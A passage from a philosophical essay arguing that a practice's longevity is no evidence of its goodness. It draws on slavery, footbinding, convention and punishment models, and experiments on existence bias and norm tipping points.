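The second line follows from the first and the fact that Virginia law had made the children of enslaved women slaves since 1662. The third follows because, under that law, a slave is by definition a person who owes obedience to an owner. The last follows if people ought, other things being equal, to do what they are under an obligation to do, a principle Searle called a tautology. A person can accept all the factual premises without approving of slavery.

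Searle could object that Jones, unlike Ann, bound himself. But the third line does not depend on Ann's consent, because Virginia law did not require it. To exclude her case, Searle would have to add that only obligations people take on voluntarily can produce an "ought". That is a plausible moral principle, but it does not follow from the meaning of "obligation", and a parent's duty to feed a child seems to be an exception.

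Virginia law also allowed a kind of consent to slavery. Under an act of 1856, free Black adults could choose a master and become slaves. Virginia generally required freed people to leave the state within a year, and some preferred slavery to losing a husband or wife who was still enslaved. A man who petitioned a court under this act used words to place himself under an obligation, just as Jones did. A judge could have certified that he was conscious, spoke English and meant what he said. Most people would think he had no moral duty to obey his new master, because the state had forced the choice on him. Hume gave a similar explanation for why nobody has to keep a promise to a robber. Both explanations depend on a moral view about when words should bind a person.

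Whether the derivation about Ann succeeds depends on what "ought" means in its last line. If it means "ought, according to the law of Virginia", the argument is sound. An abolitionist lawyer could consistently have stated that conclusion in court and helped Ann escape the same night. But if "ought" is meant morally, the step from the third line to the fifth requires the principle that a legal obligation always gives a person some moral reason to comply. That principle is not a tautology, and Ann's case is good evidence that it is false.

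The moral reading fails even with the qualification "other things being equal", which would let Searle say that Ann's obligation was real but outweighed by her claim to freedom. When something outweighs a genuine promise, part of the obligation usually remains. A woman who misses lunch with a friend because she stopped to help at a car crash did the right thing, but she still owes the friend an explanation. Ann would owe Carter nothing if she ran away, not even an apology, so her legal duty had no moral weight.

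Searle's argument therefore gives little help to anyone who ties moral value to what becomes institutionalised. It yields duties within slavery as easily as within promising, and it leaves open whether either institution is worth having. An institution's age makes no difference to the result. The law that children inherit their mothers' slavery created the same legal duties in its first year as in 1840, so the 178 years in between added nothing to Ann's obligation. Anyone who thinks those years count in the institution's favour has to show that they bear on its merit, and a derivation from its rules cannot show that.

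## Judging ideals and deciding what to do, 1955 onwards

Defenders of a persistence standard who separate evaluation from guidance can say that the standard only ranks practices and ideals. On this view, slavery may rank high because it lasted, but it doesn't follow that anyone should buy a slave or return a runaway.

An example from 1780 can test the reply. That winter the Pennsylvania Assembly was debating a bill to end slavery gradually. The law it passed in March freed nobody at once, and children born afterwards to enslaved mothers had to serve until they were 28. Imagine an abolitionist in Philadelphia called Hannah. Her brother sits in the Assembly and has asked her how to vote, and a man who has escaped from a Maryland plantation is at her door asking for shelter. She wants to know whether slavery is good and what she should do. Slavery was then legal in most of the Americas as well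 as ancient, so it does well by a persistence standard. (Whether its later abolition would let a longer-run standard condemn it is a separate question, and Hannah could not have known about that anyway.)

### Rawls on practices and the people who act within them

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. By a practice he meant an activity, such as a game or a trial, whose rules define positions, moves and penalties. If a boy asks why a certain man is in jail, his father can answer that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, his father would explain what prisons are for. A judge looks back at what the accused did, while a legislator looks ahead to what a law will achieve. A man cannot excuse himself for breaking a promise merely by saying that breaking it was best on the whole,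 any more than a batter can ask for a fourth strike on that ground. The good that promising does may still justify the practice.

Rawls wanted to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it would approve of hanging an innocent man to deter crime. He imagined an institution that would allow this, which he called "telishment", whose officials could secretly frame innocent people during a crime wave. Nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would have to fear being next. A utilitarian who considers the whole institution will therefore almost certainly reject it. Someone who judges practices by their persistence can't use the same defence, because a full description of slavery, with its auctions and patrols, makes the practice look worse but doesn't change how long it lasted.

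Under Rawls's distinction, evaluating a practice also matters most to the people who can change it. He denied that his view led to conservatism. A person can be as radical as she likes, he wrote, so long as her target is the practice and people's acceptance of it, and someone who questions the rules takes on "the office of a reformer". Hannah's brother is in that position because he has to decide whether to keep slavery. If it is a good practice, he has a reason to vote against the bill. Hannah has to decide whether to give the frightened man at the door a bed. Rawls thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and this is not one that a practice defines, so she cannot settle the question by consulting the rules of slavery.

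Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, judged slavery as a practice. He held that a practice is just if everyone in it could accept its principles in advance, without knowing which position they would occupy. A planter who might turn out to be the slave would not accept slavery. Rawls concluded that "slavery is always unjust" and that the planters' profits do not count in its favour, because planters have no moral title to them. A utilitarian can also condemn slavery, but only after checking that the profits do not outweigh the suffering.

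Rawls still allowed that people who inherit slavery may have an excuse for dismantling it piece by piece. Hannah's brother can therefore believe that slavery is unjust and vote for a bill that leaves it in place for decades. What the Assembly is willing to pass affects his vote but not his judgement of slavery. He supports the bill because it will eventually end slavery, so his judgement still explains his vote. Separating evaluation from guidance in this way is sensible, but it does not support the idea that a practice could be good even though everyone should work to abolish it.

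### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

People use the word "ought" for both evaluation and guidance. Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, describes Luckless Larry, who has lost his parents, wife, job and health insurance, and now needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there is any justice in the world, Larry ought to win the lottery. But nobody would tell him to win it if he asked what he ought to do. In the sense used for guidance, Larry ought to do only what he is able to do. Other people can hold him to account if he does not do it, and he can stop deliberating once he knows what it is.

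Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, likewise rejects the idea that what a person ought to do is simply whatever it ought to be the case that she does. Suppose a woman can keep five dollars or stake it on a coin toss that will leave her with ten dollars or nothing. The best outcome is that she bets and wins, but this is no reason to advise her to bet. Similarly, the best outcome in Pennsylvania would be immediate freedom for everyone. But if Hannah thinks that a bill for immediate freedom has one chance in twenty of passing, and that its defeat would make the gradual bill fail too, she may advise her brother to support the gradual one.

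Guidance also depends on whose conduct the people deliberating can influence. *Two kinds of agent-relativity* (Humberstone, 1991) compares planning around what other people will do to planning around milk that has already spilt. Hannah cannot persuade the planters of Maryland, so when she decides where to hide the man, she takes it as given that they will hunt for him. But she need not take their conduct as given when she judges slavery.

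All this supports the defender's claim that "slavery ought to exist" does not by itself entail "Hannah ought to help keep it going". But philosophers who separated the two kinds of "ought" usually thought they were related. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, distinguished a strict "ought", which applies only to what a person can bring about by choosing, from a wider one. A man uses the wider "ought" when he says that his country's laws ought to be different, although he knows he cannot change them alone. Sidgwick thought that the wider "ought" describes a pattern which people ought, in the strict sense, to imitate as far as they can. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Norm and Action* (1963), similarly distinguished prescriptions from what he called ideal rules, which describe what a good thing or person of some kind is like. "A watch ought to keep time" is an ideal rule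 rather than an order, but a watchmaker will still use it to decide how to build a watch.

If the defender says that slavery ought to exist, in this wider sense, then on Sidgwick's view Hannah should do what little she can to preserve it. The claim is no more acceptable if she can do nothing. Suzuki's *They Ought to Do This, But They Can’t* (2008) interprets an "ought" that people cannot comply with as a claim about what they would do if they and their circumstances had no defects. On that interpretation, the defender is claiming that people without defects, in ideal circumstances, would keep slaves.

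### A criterion of rightness and a way of deciding

Critics of utilitarianism had often objected that people cannot apply it to real decisions. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that these critics had failed to distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. A theory could give a correct account of what makes acts right and still be useless for making decisions.

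Railton developed this answer in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (1984). On his view, an act is right if it produces the best results available to the agent, but people often get better results by not aiming at them. For example, a timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve. Railton also imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people reason as Kantians. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would then have reason to convert everyone to Kantianism, including themselves, yet their theory would still be true.

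The defender can say that lasting is likewise only a criterion of right action, and that people should decide by following their consciences. Hannah follows hers and lets the man in. But the criterion still implies a judgement of what she did. In one of Railton's examples, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, who is feeling low, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan may have done the wrong act even if he has the best character available to him, because a man who would have stayed at home might do less good over his whole life. If the right act is the one that best preserves lasting institutions, the defender has to say that Hannah did wrong by sheltering the man, though perhaps from a conscience that is useful on the whole.

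The defender also has to say which conscience people should develop. Railton says it is an empirical question which ways of deciding best promote the good, and this is his reply to critics who might complain that he gives no guidance. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend deciding mainly by rules. In either case people use the criterion to choose their rules and habits, so it guides them indirectly. If the good consists of lasting institutions, people should develop whatever conscience keeps institutions going. Consciences like Hannah's were helping to end an institution in Pennsylvania, so by this standard she would have reason to ignore hers.

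### Good knives, good roots and good institutions

The defender might avoid these problems by treating the evaluation as a plain statement of fact. Geach (1956) argued in *Good and Evil* that nothing is simply good, only good of some kind. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper sight can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You could not learn that it is a good car this way, because there is no separate fact that it is good. Geach compared "good" to "big", since a big flea is not a big animal. What makes a knife good differs from what makes a stomach good, but once we know the kind, calling something a good one describes it. Calling a man a good burglar is not recommending burglary, and the description will affect a choice only if someone wants a burglar, as a commando leader planning a raid might.

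Philippa Foot applied this idea to living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001). An oak has good roots if they are deep and strong enough to support a tall, heavy tree. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective. Foot thought that human vices were defects in a similar sense, because people need others to keep promises and to help them in trouble. A defender of persistence may argue that if roots are good because they help the oak live, then perhaps an institution is good if it helps a society, or itself, to continue.

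But the word "institution" covers courts, marriages, banks and slave auctions, and it is hard to find one purpose they all share, as all knives are for cutting. Geach thought "event" was too empty a word to provide a standard of goodness. He considered it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event, although it was plainly a bad thing to happen to a living organism. "Institution" is not quite so empty, but its meaning does not make lasting the standard. Narrower kinds of institution have clearer standards. A good court decides cases fairly, so a court that has taken bribes for three centuries is a bad court despite its age. A good plantation, in the planter's sense, produces plenty of tobacco at low cost. Hannah can agree that the man at her door escaped from a good plantation, but that gives her no reason to send him back.

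Whether durability is a merit depends on what else is true of the thing that lasts. A knife is better if it stays sharp for years, because people want to cut with it. A leak that lasts for years is worse than one that stops by itself. We can't tell whether slavery's long duration counts for or against it unless we already know whether slavery was good or bad.

Foot's account also helps the defender much less than the example of the roots suggests. Roots serve the oak they belong to, whereas slavery served the planters by ruining the lives of other members of their society. Foot started from what human beings need to live well. Enslaved people have those needs too, so her approach gives reason to condemn slavery even where a society depended on it to survive.

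Not everyone accepts Geach's claim about "good" and "bad". Someone who says a famine was bad does not mean it was a poor example of a famine. If "slavery is bad" is a judgement of this sort, Hannah is not asking how well slavery performs as a member of some kind, and facts about knives and roots do not answer her question.

Geach thought judging human action was a special case. Many people never need a burglar, but everyone has to choose how to act, so calling a way of acting good or bad bears on everyone's choices. If "slavery is good" means that keeping slaves is a good way to act, it bears on Hannah's choice and guides her wrongly.

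### A ranking that never affects a choice

The defender could accept all this and say that the ranking has no bearing on what anyone should do. Hannah would then get no bad advice from the ranking, but it would be unclear why she should regard it as an answer to her question about whether slavery is good.

A judgement can be moral even if nobody can act on it. People today condemn slavery in ancient Rome, although they cannot free any Roman slaves. Their judgement affects how they feel about the slaves and the owners, and it implies that a Roman who could have freed his slaves had a reason to do so. If the defender's "good" has similar implications, Hannah should feel some regret at slavery's decline even as she hides the man from his pursuers. That regret seems misplaced, whatever she goes on to do.

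If "good" does not have even these implications, it means little more than "long-lived". A forester can list the oldest trees in a wood without admiring them or wanting to keep them. Hart could consistently say that a rule was valid law but too evil to obey, because calling a rule valid does not praise it. A defender of the definition who uses "good" in the same neutral way avoids contradiction, but no longer has an account of moral value. Peirce's order of the sciences is no precedent for this neutral use, because he made ethics depend on esthetics so that what people found admirable would shape the ends they adopted.

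### Principles between the ranking and the choice

In its most plausible form, the defender's position allows the evaluation to affect choices, but only through further principles. Applied to Hannah, it might run as follows:

1. A practice is better, other things being equal, the longer it can last.
2. People have a reason to support good practices, but they must not hold anyone captive to do so.
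3. So Hannah should shelter the man, and her brother should vote for the bill.

Many reasonable views have this structure. A doctor may think it would be good for her patient to live longer, and still refuse to force an operation on him. An art collector may think a painting superb and know that he must not steal it. In such cases something is good, but a separate principle limits what people may do to get or keep it.

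Slavery differs from these cases because holding people captive is part of the practice. The collector could buy the painting instead of stealing it, but a planter cannot keep slaves without holding them captive. The principle in step 2 therefore forbids the whole practice, so the defender would be saying that slavery is a good practice that nobody may ever take part in.

The defender also has to explain where the principle comes from, and it cannot come from persistence. In 1780 the rule that you should treat others as you would want to be treated was very old, but so was the rule that an owner may recover a runaway slave, and the owner's rule had stronger support in law. If we choose the principle by how long it has lasted or how firmly institutions enforce it, Hannah may have to hand the man over.

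A reason to act might come from people's wants instead. Geach thought that the only relevant answer to "Why should I?" appealed to something the questioner wants. Hannah wants the man to be free, which gives her a reason to hide him. But the planter wants him back and, on the same account, may have a reason to pursue him. Geach hoped that acting well would be something all human beings want, but he did not equate acting well with sustaining what lasts.

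The defender could instead take the principle from a view about what people owe one another, such as Rawls's test of what everyone could accept without knowing their own position. This gives Hannah and her brother good guidance. But Rawls used his test to judge practices, and slavery fails it as a practice, not just as a set of actions. The defender would then have one standard that condemns slavery and another that approves of it, and Hannah would have decided using only the first.

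Like the planters' profits in Rawls's argument, durability should not count in slavery's favour even slightly. The defender could treat durability as one value among several by adding it to Railton's tentative list of goods that people weigh against one another, such as happiness, knowledge and autonomy. Slavery's age would then give it a little credit, which its injustice would far outweigh. But if two equally cruel slave societies of the same size lasted 50 and 300 years, this view would make the longer-lasting one better in at least one respect. That society seems worse in every respect that matters, because its people would suffer six times as many years of slavery.

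How long slavery has lasted does matter to Hannah's advice. Her brother needs to know how many members of the Assembly own slaves, which changes they would block, and whether freed people will be able to find work in a city that has relied on slavery for a century. Burke's warnings about reforming old institutions apply to these questions. Because the questions are about how to bring about change, slavery's long history bears more on guidance than on evaluation, the reverse of what the defender claimed.

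### What the distinction does for each objection

The distinction helps a little with the is-ought gap by dividing it into two gaps, one between facts and evaluations and one between evaluations and actions. A defender who says only that slavery ranks high has not yet concluded that Hannah ought to do anything, so he has not derived an order from history. But he still needs a premise to get from "slavery lasted" to "slavery is good". Replacing "Hannah ought to preserve slavery" with "slavery ought to exist" does not help him, because Russell's barrier already covers claims about what ought to be. Geach's account may close the first gap for knives and burglars, but the second remains, since someone can know that a man is a good burglar without knowing whether to hire him.

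The distinction does not help with the objection from institutionalised wrongs, because the claim that slavery was not good is an evaluation. Suppose runaways had built a free village in a swamp and a militia had destroyed it after five years. A defender who ranks practices by how long they last has to rank slavery above that village, even if he adds that Hannah should have sent the runaways food.

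## Why harmful practices last: models, history and experiments since 1969

The age of a practice is evidence of its merit only if good practices tend to outlast bad ones. Since 1969, philosophers, economists and anthropologists have worked out how a practice can last without being good, even when nearly everyone who follows it would rather stop. Their models fit some historical practices closely and others only partly.

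### Lewis on convention

In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's remark about two men rowing a boat into a definition of convention. He started from coordination problems, in which the best thing for each person to do depends on what the others do. For example, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both speakers rang back, they got the engaged tone, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller would ring back, though the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

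For Lewis, a regularity is a convention in a group if nearly everyone in the group:

1. follows it;
2. expects the others to follow it;
3. has much the same preferences as the others about who does what;
4. wants any remaining person to follow it, given that nearly everyone does;
5. would want any remaining person to follow some alternative instead, if nearly everyone followed that.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

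Condition 5 means that people could have had a different convention, but nothing in the list requires their actual convention to be as good as the alternative. Lewis thought there was some presumption that people ought to follow their conventions, because doing so suits both them and those who rely on them. A caller in Oberlin therefore has a reason to ring back. Under the opposite rule she would have had the same reason to wait, so the presumption supports following whichever rule is in place without showing that it is the better one.

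Conventions also become more secure with age. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains this with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who cannot consult one another choose whatever stands out, which is usually what everyone did last time. Ten earlier occasions make a stronger precedent than one, so each year of use makes a convention harder to leave without making it any better. Swedes switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 only because their government set a time for everyone to do it, since a driver who switched alone would have crashed.

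### A worse practice that nobody can leave alone

Suppose people in a large town meet in random pairs, and each follows practice A or practice B. Two followers of A get 2 each, two followers of B get 3 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a fraction *p* of the town follows B, a follower of A can expect 2(1 − *p*) and a follower of B can expect 3*p*. Followers of B do better only when 3*p* is more than 2(1 − *p*), which happens when more than 40% of the town follows B.

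| Share of the town following B | Expected payoff from A | Expected payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 3.0 |

If 20% of the town tries B, they do worse than their neighbours and go back to A. A town that starts with A can therefore keep it for ever and get a third less than it would under B, even if everyone knows this. Even if two followers of B got 8 each, four times as much as two followers of A, B would still spread only once more than 20% of the town followed it. Anyone who defines "good" as "lasting" has to call A and B equally good, because either can last indefinitely, even though everyone in the town does better under B.

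Someone who treats lasting only as evidence can point out that B would be harder to dislodge. Once everyone follows B, more than 60% of the town has to switch before A pays better. If people occasionally switch by accident, the town will spend most of a very long period following B. The economist Peyton Young proved a general result of this kind in 1993. But the practice that prevails in his result is the one that is harder to dislodge, which need not be the better one. Suppose followers of A start punishing any follower of B they meet, so that the follower of B loses 3 instead of getting nothing. A follower of B can then expect 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), and B pays better only when more than 62.5% of the town follows it. A is now harder to dislodge, although everyone would still do better under B.

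### Punishment and "anything else"

Punishing people takes effort and makes enemies, so it is not obvious why anyone would do it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that if punishers lose more than they gain, people who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others will do better, and punishers will remain rare.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, offered a solution in which people also punish those who fail to punish. Imagine a village where every household sacrifices a goat each year, at a cost of 5, and nobody benefits:

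1. The neighbours shun any household that skips the sacrifice, which costs that household 10. Skipping saves 5, so it does not pay.
2. Shunning costs each neighbour 1 in lost trade. But the village also shuns any neighbour who refuses to take part, so refusing costs 10.
3. The village treats anyone who protects a refuser in the same way.
4. Every household therefore sacrifices its goat, and the villagers hardly ever have to shun anyone.

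None of these steps depends on what the sacrifice does. They would work equally well if each household had to spend a day repairing the well, so in the model they can stabilise cooperation or any other behaviour. The arrangement also takes little effort to maintain, because punishers have less to do as offenders become rare, a fact that Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) rely on in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*.

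Some researchers doubt that people behave like these villagers. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions the assumption that people punish cooperators merely for not punishing others. The title of a 2024 study, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, states a finding that would narrow the result further. If people punish only those who take advantage of others, they will enforce norms of cooperation but not pointless customs.

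Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, found that people will punish others for refusing to waste money. They put participants into groups of four, and in each of 20 rounds every member could keep some money or pay it into a common pot. For each unit paid in, each member received 0.2 units, so the group lost 0.2 units. Members paid in an average of 0.7 units a round in the 15 groups that could not punish and 3.4 units in the 15 that could. The groups with punishment ended the experiment 10.8 units poorer per person than those without, leaving aside the cost of the punishment itself. In a version where the pot returned exactly what went in, punishment raised the average contribution from 1.6 to 5.6 units.

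Most people who punished said they wanted fairness or higher contributions. The researchers then showed the rules to 115 new people and paid them for matching the most common opinion about each possible contribution. More than half answered that contributing nothing was very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that wasted no money. Among 30 who saw records of earlier games with punishment, those who had seen more punishment more strongly condemned contributing nothing. That group is small, and the correlation does not show that seeing punishment changed anyone's mind.

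These results could fit the claim that people punish only selfishness, because paying into the pot looks like doing one's share. Following many harmful practices also looks like doing one's share. A man who refuses to join his family's feud, for example, seems to be letting his brothers down. But a laboratory game lasts an hour or two, so it can't show that punishment would sustain a harmful norm for centuries.

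### The duration of slavery

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compared 66 slaveholding societies. He defined slavery as the permanent, violent domination of people whom their masters had cut off from the ties of their birth and generally dishonoured. He found it in small tribal societies as well as in Greece, Rome, Korea, the Islamic world and the Americas. Mesopotamian laws regulated slavery by about 2100 BCE, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. Slavery therefore had legal backing somewhere for about 4,000 years. Ships carried some 12.5 million captives from Africa towards the Americas between the sixteenth century and the 1860s, and the United States census of 1860 counted almost four million slaves.

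The game with practices A and B explains only part of this history, because slaveholders profited from slavery and were not looking for a way out, and the slaves had no say. But slaveholders needed other people's help to recover runaways, and they got it partly by punishing those who refused. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, an American who sheltered a runaway could face a $1,000 fine and six months in prison. A federal marshal who refused to carry out a warrant could also be fined $1,000, and ordinary citizens had to assist when an officer called on them. So a marshal in Pennsylvania who hated slavery had a reason to enforce it, much like the neighbours in Boyd and Richerson's model.

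Patterson also thought that freeing some slaves helped to preserve slavery. The hope of release gave slaves a reason to work and obey, and an owner who sold a slave her freedom could spend the money on a younger one. Slavery could therefore last even though almost every slave wanted to get out of it. (Whether its injustice helped to end it, as the philosopher Joshua Cohen has argued, is a separate question.)

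### Footbinding and its sudden end

Chinese footbinding fits the model of a convention better. When a girl was about six to eight, her mother or another woman bent the girl's four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The aim was a foot about four inches long. The first 6 to 10 years were extremely painful, and Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died.

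The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem praising a dancer in "the palace style". The practice spread from the imperial court to the upper classes and then to the lower classes, and it was normal by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). In 1835 it affected 50% to 80% of Chinese women, depending on the place. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish it in 1665, with severe penalties, and failed completely. Another edict failed in 1847. But in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

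In Mackie's explanation, footbinding began with emperors who kept thousands of women and wanted to be sure that the women's children were theirs. A woman who could barely walk was easier to guard. Families just below the court copied the practice to make their daughters acceptable there, families below them did the same, and bound feet became a sign of a chaste and respectable bride. By then the original purpose no longer mattered. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they expected other parents to reject an unbound bride, and those parents had the same expectation. As in the game where everyone follows A, ordinary husbands and wives would both have been better off without footbinding, but a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried.

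Reformers found a way for families to stop together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise was the important one, because it gave unbound girls husbands. In the game, people who practise B and deal only with one another get 3 each, even if they make up just 5% of the town. A small marriage pool is a disadvantage, so Mackie calculates two thresholds:

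- The pledge group must be large enough that its members do better together than they would by binding. Every new member then benefits the others, so they have a reason to recruit.
- A larger share of the whole marriage market must change before families outside the group also do better by stopping.

Publicity about the harm lowers both thresholds, possibly long before anyone's behaviour changes. Reformers told people that nobody else in the world bound girls' feet, and one society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The 1912 ban succeeded in many places, unlike the 1665 ban.

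The anthropologist Hill Gates disputed how much the societies had achieved. The women she surveyed rarely remembered hearing of any campaign against footbinding. She found that the practice was more common where girls could earn money by sitting still to spin or weave, and she argued that it declined when factory goods replaced what they made. She and Laurel Bossen developed this account in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), drawing on interviews with 1,800 elderly women. Mackie replied to her earlier work that the two explanations complement each other, and that the societies may have influenced villagers indirectly. Gates's evidence is a serious problem for his claim about why footbinding ended in the countryside. But if she is right, parents gained from a practice that crippled their daughters, so its persistence is no better evidence of its merit than it is on Mackie's account.

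Mackie found signs of the same trap in female genital cutting. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men thought it should be abolished. Yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. Two years after his article appeared, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had invented a similar pledge without having read the article. Someone who judged footbinding by its age would have rated it highest in about 1890, just before it collapsed.

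### How large a minority has to be

The footbinding societies had reached only a small part of China when footbinding began to decline. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how large a committed minority has to be to overturn a convention. The researchers ran ten online groups of about 20 participants each. In every round, participants were paired, saw a picture of a face, proposed a name for it, and earned money if the two names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

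Minorities below about 25% failed, while those that reached 25% consistently won over most of the group. In one case a single additional confederate made the difference. The two names were equally good, so participants who calculated their expected earnings should have switched only when about half the group used the new name. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, in Atlas of Science, gives 51% as the threshold predicted by standard economic theory. But people respond to their recent partners. A participant who happens to meet three confederates in five rounds may switch, and her later partners then meet one more person who uses the new name.

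According to the abstract, the threshold will vary with the social setting, and a name for a photograph matters far less than a daughter's marriage. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler gradually changed what participants stood to gain until an established norm had become harmful to the group. Many groups kept it anyway. This happened even when members could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups gave up the norm when the researchers helped members reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

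Centola's confederates got their name adopted because they were persistent and numerous, not because the name was better. A committed quarter of a population might overturn a good convention just as easily, so being replaced is also weak evidence that a convention was bad.

### When following tradition pays

Someone who treats a custom's age as evidence in its favour can answer that most old customs are nothing like footbinding. Nunn, in *History as evolution* (2021), presents a model that best supports this answer. In each generation, some people copy a random member of the previous generation, and others work out for themselves which of two actions is best. Suppose that the right action adds 10 to a person's payoff, the wrong one subtracts 10, and working out which is right subtracts 4. Suppose also that in each generation there is a 10% chance that circumstances are drawn afresh at random.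 When few people copy, copying does better, because it usually leads to the right action without the loss of 4. As more people copy, a copied action is more likely to come from a discovery that is now out of date. The two methods do equally well when five-sixths of the population copies, and everyone then has an expected payoff of 6.

If everyone copied, the custom would be no more reliable than a coin toss, and they could expect to gain nothing from following it. Tradition is therefore worth following when circumstances are stable and enough people keep checking it, which resembles Mill's condition that people must have compared the alternatives. Some old customs seem to meet this standard. Cooks in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which makes more of its niacin available to the body and prevents the disease pellagra. They did this long before anyone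 knew about niacin.

A belief is much harder to check when checking it seems dangerous. Mackie describes groups in Nigeria who believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris during birth. No mother would risk testing this, so the belief could last for centuries whether or not it was true. Nunn's model also assumes that the person who chooses an action experiences both its benefits and its harms. Slaveholders benefited from slavery while their slaves suffered the harms, so the model cannot be used to defend slaveholders' traditions.

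### Judging goodness by age and frequency

People also approve of old and common things that nobody seems to have checked. The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported five studies in *The existence bias* (2009). Participants rated an existing arrangement more favourably than an alternative, and they found shapes more attractive when told they were more common. In *Longer is better* (2010), the psychologists varied the ages they gave for things. Participants thought better of acupuncture the older it was said to be, from 250 to 2,000 years, and they liked a painting more if they believed it dated from 1905 rather than 2005. The researchers concluded that people use age as a rule of thumb for quality.

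The acupuncture result is less clear evidence of a bias than the painting result. Participants could reasonably have thought that patients would not keep using a useless treatment for 2,000 years. A treatment's age is weak evidence that it works, since doctors bled their patients for about as long, and people who recovered anyway credited the bleeding.

Moral judgements are harder to defend in this way. In another 2009 study, Crandall, Eidelman and two colleagues found that a national sample of Americans supported the torture of suspects more when told that the practice had gone on for decades than when told that it was new. Decades of use might suggest that interrogators found torture effective, but they do not show that interrogators were entitled to use it.

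Frequency has a similar effect. *The role of a "common is moral" heuristic in the stability and change of moral norms* (2018), by Björn Lindström and colleagues, reports nine experiments that varied how often participants saw other people make altruistic or selfish choices. Participants judged both kinds of choice to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. This could help any widespread practice continue, including a selfish one, by weakening the disapproval that might have ended it.

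In *Why do people tend to infer "ought" from "is"?* (2016), Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian proposed that the tendency arises because people often explain a regularity by features of the thing itself and overlook history and accident. For example, people are more likely to say that roses are given on Valentine's Day because they are beautiful than because of florists' efforts. That explanation can lead them to think that people ought to give roses. Across five studies with 629 children and adults, participants who favoured such explanations were also more likely to think that what is typical is good. In a related 2017 study, Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two invented groups that ate different kinds of berries. The children, especially the younger ones, disapproved of a member who ate the other group's berries.

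These experiments support the same conclusion, though they are not direct replications of one another. Their results also fit Jellinek's observation that people infer rules from whatever regularly happens, so the approval of people who live under an old custom is not independent evidence that the custom is good.

The experiments neither refute nor support the claim that lasting is a sign of goodness. People can reach a true conclusion through careless reasoning, and old practices could still be better on average than new ones. But it would be circular to argue that the inference from "common" to "good" must be sound because so many people make it.

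## Does injustice undermine itself in the long run? 1973 to 2026

Footbinding and legal slavery lasted for many centuries before they ended. Someone who defends a persistence standard can therefore admit that harmful practices often last a long time but deny that they last for ever. On this view, critics who cite slavery have judged too early, because wrongs disappear given enough time. Several thinkers have proposed mechanisms that might make this happen.

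### Hayek on competition between groups

The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the best-known proposal in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979). People follow many rules, such as those about property and contracts, that nobody designed and few could justify. Hayek thought that groups had come upon different rules largely by accident. In his account, groups whose rules let strangers trade and rely on one another grew richer, raised more children and attracted outsiders, while groups with worse rules shrank or copied their neighbours. This process works even if nobody understands what a rule is for, whereas Burke's argument about inherited knowledge needed people to notice faults and repair them.

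But a group can outgrow its neighbours without giving its members better lives. Suppose two peoples each begin with 1,000 members. One lives well and grows by 0.2% a year. The other eats badly and works harder but has more surviving children and grows by 0.5% a year. After 500 years the first has about 2,700 members and the second about 12,100.

Something similar may have happened when farming began about 10,000 years ago. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, notes that the average early farmer was probably worse off in many ways than a forager. Yet almost everywhere, farmers killed or absorbed the foragers they met, because farmland supports many more people and its surplus can feed soldiers. No nomadic foragers on record let one man give another orders, but large farming populations could not function without rulers, and larger populations tended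 to defeat smaller ones. Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets studied six historical empires and found that each tenfold increase in population came with another level of hierarchy. If competition between groups produced these societies, they won because they had more people and stronger armies.

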